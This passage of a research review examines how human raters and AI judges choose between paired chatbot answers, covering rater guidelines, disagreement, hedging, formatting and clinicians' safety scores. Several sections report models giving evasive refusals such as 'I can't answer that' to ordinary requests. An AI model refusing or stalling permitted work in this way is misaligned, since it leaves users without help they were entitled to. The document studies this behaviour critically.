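| Anthropic, 2022 | Avoid chatter and needless questions | Be humble; admit limits, then help | No general rule in the published excerpts |
| InstructGPT | Don't ramble or repeat the question | Correct false premises | No general rule in the published excerpts |
| Sparrow | Stay on topic; don't repeat | Make only plausible statements | No rule |
| Open Assistant | Don't bury the answer in extra detail | Penalise missing caveats | Penalise replies that are hard to read |
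| HelpSteer2-Preference | Penalise needless length; prefer the shorter answer in a tie | Prefer expressed uncertainty if no definite answer exists | Prefer better formatting, even over clarity |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Ignore length itself, except in a tie | Generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty | Treat formatting as part of clarity |

The same rater could choose differently depending on which row's instructions they followed. LAION told volunteers not to rank replies by length and to penalise those without adequate warnings, which favours Response B if frost is a real danger. Nvidia's 2024 raters considered instruction-following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. If they decided that no definite answer was possible, B's doubts counted in its favour on correctness. If they thought both answers were correct, they compared formatting next, where B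 could also win for its bullets, and Response A's brevity mattered only after that.

### What the written reasons add

A written reason can make a vote for Response A less ambiguous. "It answers the question straight away" and "tomatoes survive 2 °C" would lead a developer to make different changes. The reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference average about four sentences. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify them; 77.5% mentioned helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Some raters wrote that the two responses were equally good, although the interface had required them to pick one.

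But the form influences the reasons raters write, because they had just marked every response on those same five traits. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 38.0% of the reasons for programming questions mention verbosity, compared with 31.3% for general questions. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because Nvidia had told the programming raters to check whether the code had enough comments.

The percentages also depend heavily on how researchers count. The 2024 paper's keyword search found correctness in 12.9% of HelpSteer2-Preference's reasons, while the 2025 paper's found it in 67.7%. Complexity comes last in every count, but the order of the other traits changes.

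The reasons were useful to people studying the choices, but they did not improve prediction in Nvidia's experiment. Nvidia trained several AI judges on the same pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which the better response is already known. A judge trained to write a reason before its verdict scored 88.1%, one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 91.5%.

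### Giving the instructions to an AI judge

*Constitutional AI* (2022) presents Anthropic's method for having a language model, instead of a human rater, compare pairs of responses. One model writes two responses to a prompt. An AI judge then reads the prompt, both responses and one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Under one principle, the judge should choose the less harmful response but avoid a preachy one. Anthropic used the AI judge only for harmlessness and still relied on human choices for helpfulness.

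The AI judge produces a probability instead of a bare vote. If it gives "A" a probability of p, the reward model's scores a and b are trained with this loss:

loss = −p × log σ(a − b) − (1 − p) × log σ(b − a)

When p is 1, this is the loss used for human choices. When p is 0.7, the loss is smallest with A's score 0.85 above B's and rises if the gap widens further, so the reward model learns a modest difference from an uncertain verdict.

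The principle given to an AI judge can decide which response it chooses. It would probably choose Response A if told to "Choose the response that answers the question in its first sentence", and B if told to "Choose the response that mentions conditions that could change the answer". If a developer drew one of these two invented principles at random each time, the tomato pair would get contradictory labels, and the reward model would learn to score the answers about equally. The labels would combine two standards, much as they do when raters want different things.

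Nvidia also built an AI judge from HelpSteer3-Preference, using much shorter guidelines than its raters had. The judge's guidelines cover accuracy, clarity, relevance and detail, but omit the rule about uncertain questions and the preference for the shorter answer in a tie. Nvidia rewarded the judge for matching the human scores, so it could still have learned those rules from the data.

The public documents from OpenAI and Anthropic are broader than any of these instructions. Both companies want responses to leave out needless caveats but express real doubt. When OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024, it said researchers and data labellers would use the document as a guideline when creating RLHF data. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. Neither company's statement explains how a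 judge applies a general passage about caveats to a particular pair of responses.

### Revising a guideline

Raters soon meet pairs they can't judge from the instructions alone. A developer can then have several people judge the same pairs independently, examine the disagreements, write a rule for the disputed cases and have the pairs judged again. None of the projects described here has published a full such cycle. OpenAI amended the InstructGPT instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent, Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its regular workers on Slack, and LAION invited anyone to propose changes on GitHub.

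The best-documented change in rater instructions concerns evasive answers. In Anthropic's early harmlessness comparisons, workers judged only harm, and models trained on those comparisons often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the evaluations in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic therefore told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two similarly harmless responses over the more evasive one. Workers applied this rule to new comparisons but did not re-judge the old ones, which Anthropic kept using to train reward models. This evidence therefore doesn't show how many of the earlier choices the rule would have reversed.

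Nvidia changed the wording of its guidelines between 2024 and 2025 without testing the effect. Formatting was a separate criterion that outranked clarity in 2024, and became part of clarity in 2025. Nvidia softened the rule on uncertainty from "should be preferred" to "should generally be preferred". It also tied the strength of a preference to the difference between the two helpfulness marks, so a close match between marks and preferences in the later data is partly a result of the instructions.

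In an invented example of a full cycle, six raters judge the tomato pair and split evenly. Those who chose A write that B never answers the question, and those who chose B write that A ignores frost. The developer notices that one answer could meet both complaints and writes a rule: "Prefer a response that gives an answer. If both do, or neither does, prefer the one that mentions a risk the user could act on tonight." Under this rule A wins, because B never says whether the plant will survive. A third response, "It will probably survive, but cover it in case of frost", would beat both.

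The second round should include new pairs and new raters, since people who took part in the discussion may remember the agreed verdict. It should also include pairs that could expose side effects. If the rule leads raters to prefer a toast recipe that warns about burns, the developer needs to narrow the rule. Higher agreement in the second round would mean raters understand the rule, but the developer would still have to find out whether it serves gardeners better.

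### Whose judgment the choices record

Nvidia tells HelpSteer raters to prefer the shorter answer in a tie, so an analyst who finds that they favour brevity between otherwise equal answers may just have rediscovered Nvidia's rule. The same goes for a preference for answers that express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. On points like these, it is fair to object that detailed instructions replace the raters' judgment with that of whoever wrote the instructions.

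But the objection doesn't hold for every choice made under detailed instructions. Nvidia's raters still had to decide whether a question had a definite answer, whether a table was appropriate and whether an extra sentence was irrelevant. Their raw kappa of 0.489 suggests that they often disagreed.

A company that gives raters vague instructions can still influence what counts as helpful. Anthropic chose its regular workers for the quality of their conversations and advised them on hard cases in private Slack messages, so its own preferences could shape the data. Outsiders can read Nvidia's rule about ties and argue with it, which is much harder to do with private advice.

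How detailed the instructions should be depends on what the developer wants to learn. To find out how many caveats gardeners want, it should give raters no instructions about caveats. If it has already decided how many caveats responses should include, it should write down that rule and use the comparisons to check that raters can apply it. To study raters' own criteria in existing data, it should look at the pairs that the instructions don't settle.

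## Studies of people judging pairs of answers

Raters who have read the same guidelines still choose different answers, and their disagreements are a good place to look for unwritten criteria. Some researchers have examined disputed pairs by hand or compared one person's votes with everyone else's. Others have experimentally changed an answer's tone to see how people react.

### Why raters disagree

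Nvidia drops the most disputed pairs from its HelpSteer2 data, which makes the rest more consistent but hides what people disagreed about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the individual judgments, including those on disputed pairs. They took about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, inferring each rater's preference from the helpfulness scores, and about 10,000 from MultiPref, where four raters had compared each pair directly.

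In one study, researchers called a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater thought the difference was large. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently labelled another 50 pairs from each collection. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to more than 100%.

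| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
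| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In an example of the first cause, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints the prompt a real server would show and waits for a command. Either could be what the user wanted. The example for verbosity is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person.

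The list of causes has no entry for hedging or directness, although a rater might well have objected to "it depends" in the second necklace answer. Someone using the list to label the tomato pair would probably choose verbosity and format, even though the gardeners are arguing about frost. The researchers also inferred the causes from the responses, not from explanations by the raters. Agreement among the researchers was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6 in both collections, so the percentages are approximate.

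Even so, factual and other errors play a part in at most a quarter of these disagreements, and style plays a part in far more. This is evidence against treating a minority vote as a careless mistake, but reward models tend to score responses as if it were one. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined marks. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average where raters agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. A developer who looked only at the scores would see a clear winner in both cases.

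### A separate ranking for each person

If people who disagree about single pairs have consistently different standards, their votes should rank AI models differently. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times in a public set of Arena votes. It then measured how closely each personal ranking matched the ranking from everyone's votes, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

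With Bradley–Terry scores, the match averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

That conclusion is too strong, because a ranking based on so few votes is mostly luck. The data covers 20 models, so a person with 25 votes has seen each model two or three times. A model that appears twice, with an even chance of winning each time, will win both or lose both half the time, and the Bradley–Terry method then can't give it a finite score. Personal rankings would therefore look erratic even if all 115 people had the same taste.

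The researchers also used Elo, a rating system from chess. Elo starts every model at the same rating and changes that rating by at most 32 points per vote, so a lucky streak distorts it less. On the same votes, the average match under Elo was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry scores reflect personal tastes that Elo smooths out, but noise could produce the same gap. To test this, one could split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves match each other better than they match the overall ranking.

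The users also asked about different things. One concentrated on history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. A model that is good at history would rank higher for the first person even if both applied the same criteria. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted personal Elo ratings from a user's topics and writing style with 35% less error than by assuming that everyone's ratings are average. However, they tested this on only 18 people and had used the same 18 to choose the prediction model's design, which makes the result look better than it is.

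### When both answers are acceptable

Two people can share a standard and still vote differently if both answers meet it. An assistant asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that a forced choice can create an apparent consensus. If raters must pick one answer, the data will always contain a winner, and the other answer will look worse.

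One study tested the idea by having people judge each response separately instead of choosing between them. Twenty Malaysians read prompts about matters such as language, religion and work, each with three AI responses. Three people marked each response acceptable or unacceptable and gave a reason. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the three responses. Training only on the most accepted response would have discarded the other acceptable ones. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

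The 79% is close to what chance would produce. People accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The figure therefore suggests that people were fairly easy to satisfy, but it isn't evidence that they agreed on particular responses. Some responses were also much alike, because the models gave similarly cautious answers to sensitive prompts.

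Chua and colleagues did not ask for a forced choice, so they don't know how often people had a clear favourite among the responses they accepted. Someone can be content with either tomato answer and still prefer the short one. But Chua and colleagues' main point, that the losing answer may also have been acceptable, doesn't depend on the percentages.

### Assertive answers and the errors in them

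In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, judge answers from several language models. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Workers saw two answers at a time but scored each one, so these are not strictly side-by-side comparisons.

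The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less.

The researchers also included answers to a different request as an attention check. Over 97% of the time, workers correctly scored these lower than the answer beside them. But workers also rated them as less factually accurate, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their poor overall impression of these answers had apparently affected their judgment of the facts.

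In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers by giving five models hidden instructions to respond cautiously and uncertainly, authoritatively and persuasively, in simple language, or in complex language. Separate groups of workers rated the quality of the 1,500 answers, how assertive and complex they were, and whether they contained errors. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves, about 60 for each instruction and 60 with no instruction, to estimate the true error rates.

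| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by workers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers reported factual errors more often in cautious answers than in authoritative ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers but at about a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The workers' instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Quality scores also correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity (0.53).

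The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model in cautious mode replied "I don't know much about making sloe gin" and described ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks that answer down is reacting to the missing recipe. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Of the cautious answers, 24% were refusals, compared with 3.5% of answers given with no special instruction. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared error rates, but refusals may explain part of the difference in quality scores.

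With only about 60 answers per instruction, the difference between the researchers' 12.5% and 24.6% could also be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. There is therefore good evidence that workers missed errors in confident answers, but weaker evidence that confidence alone raised the scores.

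The order of the questions mattered too. Overall scores were more closely related to an answer's errors when workers had just checked it for errors than when they only gave a score. Asking about errors first may help a developer who wants raters to take factual errors seriously.

### Wrong answers and short answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) deliberately put flaws into AI-written answers and compared them in pairs. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short. In the tomato example, this would be like preferring a detailed list with a false claim about frost to a single correct sentence.

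Crowd workers had trouble judging accuracy even when it was the only question. A 2023 version of *Style Over Substance* gives Elo ratings for accuracy alone. Short answers with several major factual errors received 955 from the crowd, and correct short answers received 963. With an eight-point difference, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Expert raters were much better at finding the errors, though they missed some. When judging helpfulness, the experts preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowd did.

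As a remedy, Wu and Aji asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made AI judges noticeably better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd's judgments, probably because a separate question helps only if the person answering it can spot the error.

Crowd studies can measure what non-experts notice on a quick reading, but not which answer they would choose after learning that one was wrong. Collecting more votes won't help if most voters miss the same errors. The workers also had no stake in the answers. A gardener with tomatoes outside may read a frost warning more carefully than a worker paid per pair.

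### Experiments with expressed uncertainty

A cleaner test of hedging would add a hedge to an answer and change nothing else. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to this than the sloe gin experiment. People worked with an AI partner and could accept or reject each of its turns. In one condition, the researchers hedged only the turns that were wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%.

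In another condition, the AI hedged based on its own uncertainty, and 69% of the hedges were on turns where it was wrong. When it hedged on a correct turn, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When it was wrong but did not hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. None of the differences in this condition was statistically significant, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, they suggest that hedging by a poorly calibrated assistant could put people off good answers without protecting them from the bad answers it states plainly.

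Two other experiments vary whether people see any uncertainty. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants answered ten yes-or-no questions and could then revise their answers. Before revising, some saw nothing new, some saw a model's answer, and some saw the answer with the model's stated confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment with eight questions, in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty or uncertainty marked on individual words, parts of the reasoning, or the whole answer. They could follow links or search the web before deciding.

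These three experiments measure what people do with an answer. Participants don't choose between a hedged and an unhedged version of the same answer, so the results can't show whether a useful hedge wins or loses votes. Zhou and colleagues found a bias against hedges in existing preference datasets, so an answer with a frost warning that could save someone's tomatoes might lose to the same answer without it.

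### Clinicians' choices and their own safety scores

Checking whether the preferred answer is the better one requires a second measure, such as the fact check used in an audit of Arena, or a separate safety score. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used safety scores from MOOVE, a platform where more than 700 clinicians compared 13 language models' answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. The clinicians made 26,804 choices. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations). A score of −1 or −2 means that the answer has a clinically meaningful fault.

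The researchers had all the data they needed for 5,168 pairs in which the same clinician conducted both tasks, choosing one answer and scoring both. These pairs can be used to measure how often a clinician's choice conflicted with their own scores.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
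| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Clinicians chose the answer they considered more harmful in one of every 25 choices. When the two harmlessness scores differed, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, giving more weight to the 46.0% of choices where the chosen answer was no safer than the other, but in most of those the two scores were equal. Clinicians also chose the answer that handled uncertainty better 93% of the time when the scores for that differed, so they did not generally penalise well-judged doubt.

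Equal scores are still a problem for anyone using clinicians' choices as a safety test. When two answers are equally safe or equally dangerous, the clinician has to choose on some other basis. In 19.8% of pairs, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available criteria.

The choices and scores may also match closely partly because clinicians give higher safety scores to answers they like, much as the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study rated the facts in an irrelevant answer lower. A stronger test would have one clinician choose between the answers and another score them. Even then, the scores would be opinions about safety rather than records of what happened to patients.

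Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the choices from different features of the answers. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when a model predicts no better than chance and approaches 1 as its predictions become perfect. A model using only accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.551, while one using length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588. The researchers call the second group surface features and conclude that these outweigh safety.

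The difference is small, and calling clarity and completeness "surface features" is questionable, because they are clinicians' ratings and a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. All the information together reached only 0.731, much less than the sum of the two groups' separate figures, so the groups largely overlap. Adding safety scores to the surface features improved prediction by at most 0.143, and adding surface features to the safety scores improved it by at most 0.180. The data therefore can't clearly separate a preference for thorough answers from a preference for safe ones.

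Refusals and advice to seek urgent care barely predicted which answers clinicians chose (pseudo-R² = 0.0002). The researchers take this as a sign that clinicians weren't biased against caution. But both behaviours were rare in the answers, so they could have decided few choices even if clinicians were biased.

The ranking of whole models is the weakest part of the evidence. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B to every other model, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were failures, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last in preference. However, the models did not all answer the same questions, and only some had to interpret ECGs (traces of the heart's electrical activity). Of the ECG answers, 89.9% had a clinically meaningful fault in accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% of the endocrinology answers. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, the rank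 correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is close to zero, although a chart in the same paper shows a correlation of −0.64.

The researchers also built an adjusted leaderboard by reversing each vote in which a clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then fitting the Bradley–Terry model again. Several models changed rank. This adjustment doesn't address pairs in which both answers are dangerous, so a developer needs the failure rates for those.

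### Comparing answers or scoring them one at a time

Comparisons can be useful even when people also score each answer, because scores need a consistent standard. Arena asks for votes instead of scores for this reason. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) explain in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* that a rater who scores items one by one has to keep an abstract idea constant, while a rater who compares two items only has to decide which fits the idea better. Comparisons can also pick up differences too small for a five-point scale, as Nvidia's did between responses with equal helpfulness scores.

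On the other hand, comparisons can take far more work. Twenty answers need 20 scores, but they make 190 possible pairs.

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 15 engineers, data scientists and researchers at IBM to evaluate answers with the help of an AI judge. The participants wrote criteria for the judge, looked at its verdicts and revised the criteria until they were satisfied. They did this for three tasks: choosing the best summary of an article, checking whether an email was inclusive, and checking whether a chatbot's answer was faithful to a company document. They did each task twice, once with the judge scoring single answers and once with it comparing pairs.

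Seven participants preferred scoring, four preferred comparison and the other four said it depended on the task. Those who preferred scoring liked having more control and a verdict on each answer. One pointed out that comparison would still rank a set of entirely bad answers, but the order would be irrelevant. Those who preferred comparison found the criteria easier to write, especially for summaries, where one participant called "goodness" very abstract. They could write a single sentence instead of defining every level of a scale.

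A vague sentence is easier to write partly because it leaves more undecided. One participant thought an inclusive holiday email should mention every festival, another thought it should mention none, and a third checked whether the gifts stayed within a $40 limit. All three could have asked the judge to pick "the more inclusive email" without noticing that they disagreed. The scoring format at least pushed people to specify what a "yes" required, and they revised and reran their criteria more often when using it.

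Participants also rated the judge's explanations as more helpful under the scoring method, by 0.73 points on a five-point scale. But the explanations were easier to find in that version of the software, which may explain the difference. Their trust in the judge did not differ significantly between the two methods.

Fifteen people are enough to discover reasons for liking each method, but far too few to establish which is more popular. If seven out of 15 randomly chosen practitioners preferred a method, the share among all practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three-quarters. These 15 weren't randomly chosen, since they all worked for one company and some had used the software before. Their preferences also don't show which method gives more accurate verdicts.

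Gooding and colleagues' pilot shows why researchers need to check stated preferences against behaviour. Six trained raters at Google had been choosing the best of five summaries. The researchers then gave them a new interface, with a tool for highlighting words, and asked them to rank as many of the top summaries as they wished. All six said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Average agreement on the best summary, measured by kappa, fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. The pilot can't show which change caused the drop, because the task and the interface changed together and the raters were new to both.

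A developer can combine scoring and comparison. Hosking and colleagues showed workers two answers side by side and asked them to score each one separately, because earlier research had found that raters agreed most that way. Nvidia and MOOVE collected both scores and choices. For the tomato question, a rater could choose between A and B and then say whether each would be good enough on its own. The developer would then know whether the preferred answer was good or just less bad than the other.

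## Statistical analyses of collected preference data

Researchers can also look for criteria in votes that others have collected. Public collections contain far more votes than any experiment with hired raters, but most of the votes don't include a reason.

### Finding the traits in a set of pairs

Researchers usually pick a trait in advance, such as length, and test whether it predicts the votes. This can't reveal a trait nobody thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) describes a method for finding the traits first and examining the votes afterwards.

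It starts by turning each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the response's meaning, and subtracting one list from the other. This cancels most of what the two responses share. For the tomato answers, the difference would contain little about tomatoes and would mostly reflect A's flat "yes" and B's bullets, caveats and advice to cover the plant.

A list of 1,536 differences is too long for a person to read, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a few reusable components called features. They use 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in any one pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of the trait it represents and negative if the second does. They also tried 64 and 128 features, but the extra ones mostly repeated the others and did not improve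 predictions of the votes.

Next, Movva and colleagues use GPT-5 to describe what separates the responses in five pairs where a feature is very strong, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then judges which response fits the description better in each of 300 other pairs. They keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 descriptions pass in a typical dataset. The average correlation is only 0.33, so a description is a rough guide to what its feature measures.

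Only the last step uses the votes. A separate logistic regression for each feature predicts the vote from that feature and the difference in word count. This gives the change in win rate associated with the feature when length is held constant. A figure of −14 means that a response's win rate is 14 percentage points lower when it has more of the feature than the other response, compared with when it has less. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the responses, this means winning about 43% of the time instead of 57%.

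### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the traits that differ between the paired responses, which are the only traits on which votes can show a preference. Expressed preferences are the traits that predict which response the rater chose.

A developer can check which preferences a dataset can measure before paying any raters, because the check requires no votes. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment both gave people the same instruction to start conversations about their values, but the responses they collected vary in different ways. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ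 more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A developer who wants to know how people react to refusals would learn much more from PRISM.

### Directness, doubt and structure in the votes

The method was applied to seven collections. Besides PRISM, Community Alignment and Arena, these included HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety. Unlike the rest, the Reddit collection contains responses written by people, and the "choice" is the comment with at least twice as many upvotes. The seventh, a training mixture called Tulu 3, has no feature clearly about hedging.

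| Trait | Collection | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Community Alignment | Concrete suggestions, without an ethical or philosophical detour | +36 | 24% |
| Directness | HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| Hedging | Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Hedging | Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
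| Hedging | PKU-SafeRLHF | Tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 | 12% |
| Hedging | Community Alignment | An answer that depends on the person's circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Expressed uncertainty | HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| Expressed uncertainty | PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 | 12% |
| Expressed uncertainty | PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
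| Structure | Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Structure | Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Structure | PRISM | One general answer without lists or steps | +5 | 16% |

The +3 for tentative language in PKU-SafeRLHF is probably noise, because only seven of the 16 features significantly predicted the choice and ten had larger effects than tentative language.

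The HH-RLHF feature on uncertainty combines honest doubt with evasion. If a gardener asks about a plant, "I don't know, because I can't tell how exposed the plant is" and "Sorry, what do you mean?" could both score highly on it, although only the first gives the gardener any information. The mixture isn't specific to one embedding model, because the researchers repeated the analysis with a different one and got a very similar feature, about deflecting a question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge.

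The feature measures whether a response expresses uncertainty "instead of" giving an answer, so a response that does both, such as "It will probably survive, but a clear sky could bring ground frost", need not score highly on it. In its example about the price of flights to Atlanta, Anthropic had told its workers to prefer that kind of response. The 14-point penalty is therefore compatible with raters welcoming uncertainty when it came with an answer.

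PRISM fits this reading. Its raters marked down both responses that offered uncertainty instead of an answer and responses that asserted definitive opinions. They disliked a refusal to take any position on a controversial topic even more, at −14. They seem to have wanted a balanced answer with some substance. But PRISM's conversations are often about abortion or religion, where a firm opinion can annoy people for reasons unrelated to calibration.

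None of these figures shows how raters treat warranted doubt. The features come from the responses alone, so a caveat about frost counts the same whether the forecast is 2 °C or 20 °C. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because correctness might have dominated the votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Those questions would have made it easiest to check whether a hedge was justified.

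The result for structure is clearer, although raters were not unanimous. Many raters in Community Alignment judged enough conversations to be compared individually, and their preference for lists over prose varied more than any other preference. An estimated 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, so a model that always answers in bullets would please most of these raters but regularly annoy this minority.

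### How much of the choice the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested their features by using them to predict votes, and measured success with AUC. AUC is the chance that the model gives the first response better odds in a random pair that the first response won than in a random pair that the second response won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over five collections, the features scored 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same votes scored 0.766.

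That average is a good result for about four readable traits per pair, but scores varied widely between datasets. On Arena the features scored 0.700, nearly matching the reward model's 0.716. On HH-RLHF they scored 0.587 against 0.789. The best-known finding about uncertainty therefore comes from the dataset that the features explain worst. The missing prompts may partly explain the low score, since adding information about how each response relates to its prompt improved an embedding-based prediction more on HH-RLHF than on average.

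The second check used explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. An AI judge compared 5,000 of these with the features active in the same pair. It matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. In one match, a rater praised a response for saying that different jobs call for different levels of language skill, and complained that another was "being too strict". The matching feature was about answers that depend on circumstances.

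However, the judge ignored direction. It counted the feature "does not discuss AI" as a match when the rater wrote that they loved the discussion of AI. The check is good evidence that the features pick up things raters notice, but it provides little evidence about whether raters like them.

In a third check, three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 of the features that predicted votes. By their median ratings, all 47 were easy to interpret and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

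### Reversing a thousand votes

The strongest expressed preference on Arena is against refusals, at −31 points. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one response usually refuses a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other complies, and voters nearly always choose the one that complies.

Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the altered data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other subjects. Ranking models with the altered votes also changed the leaderboard scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro.

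This is the most practical result in the paper, because it links a named trait to particular votes and shows that changing those votes changes the reward model. Changing the votes also replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers', which is easy to defend for illegal requests. Reversing the votes linked to the uncertainty feature in HH-RLHF would be a mistake, because it would reward confused non-answers along with honest doubt.

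### Separating doubt from evasion

Researchers can keep the two apart by defining them separately from the start. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that tests 40 hand-picked traits, including "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more" and "has a more avoidant tone". The toolkit can also generate traits using an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI. For each pair of responses and each trait, an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks the response that shows more of the trait or marks the trait as not distinguishing them.

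The toolkit compares these picks with the human choices and combines two numbers:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge saw a difference in the trait. Kappa is −1 if the response with more of the trait always lost, 0 if it won half the time and 1 if it always won. Strength is relevance multiplied by kappa. On Arena, acknowledging limits has a relevance of 0.27 and a kappa of −0.18, so its strength is −0.05. An avoidant tone has a similar strength, −0.07, but its relevance is only 0.11 and its kappa is −0.66. Strength helps find the traits that affect many votes, but it obscures how often voters reject the response with more of a rare trait.

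Converting kappa back into a win rate makes the difference easier to see. MultiPref, the third collection, has ratings from both experts and non-experts.

| The response that… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 62% | 75% | 73% |
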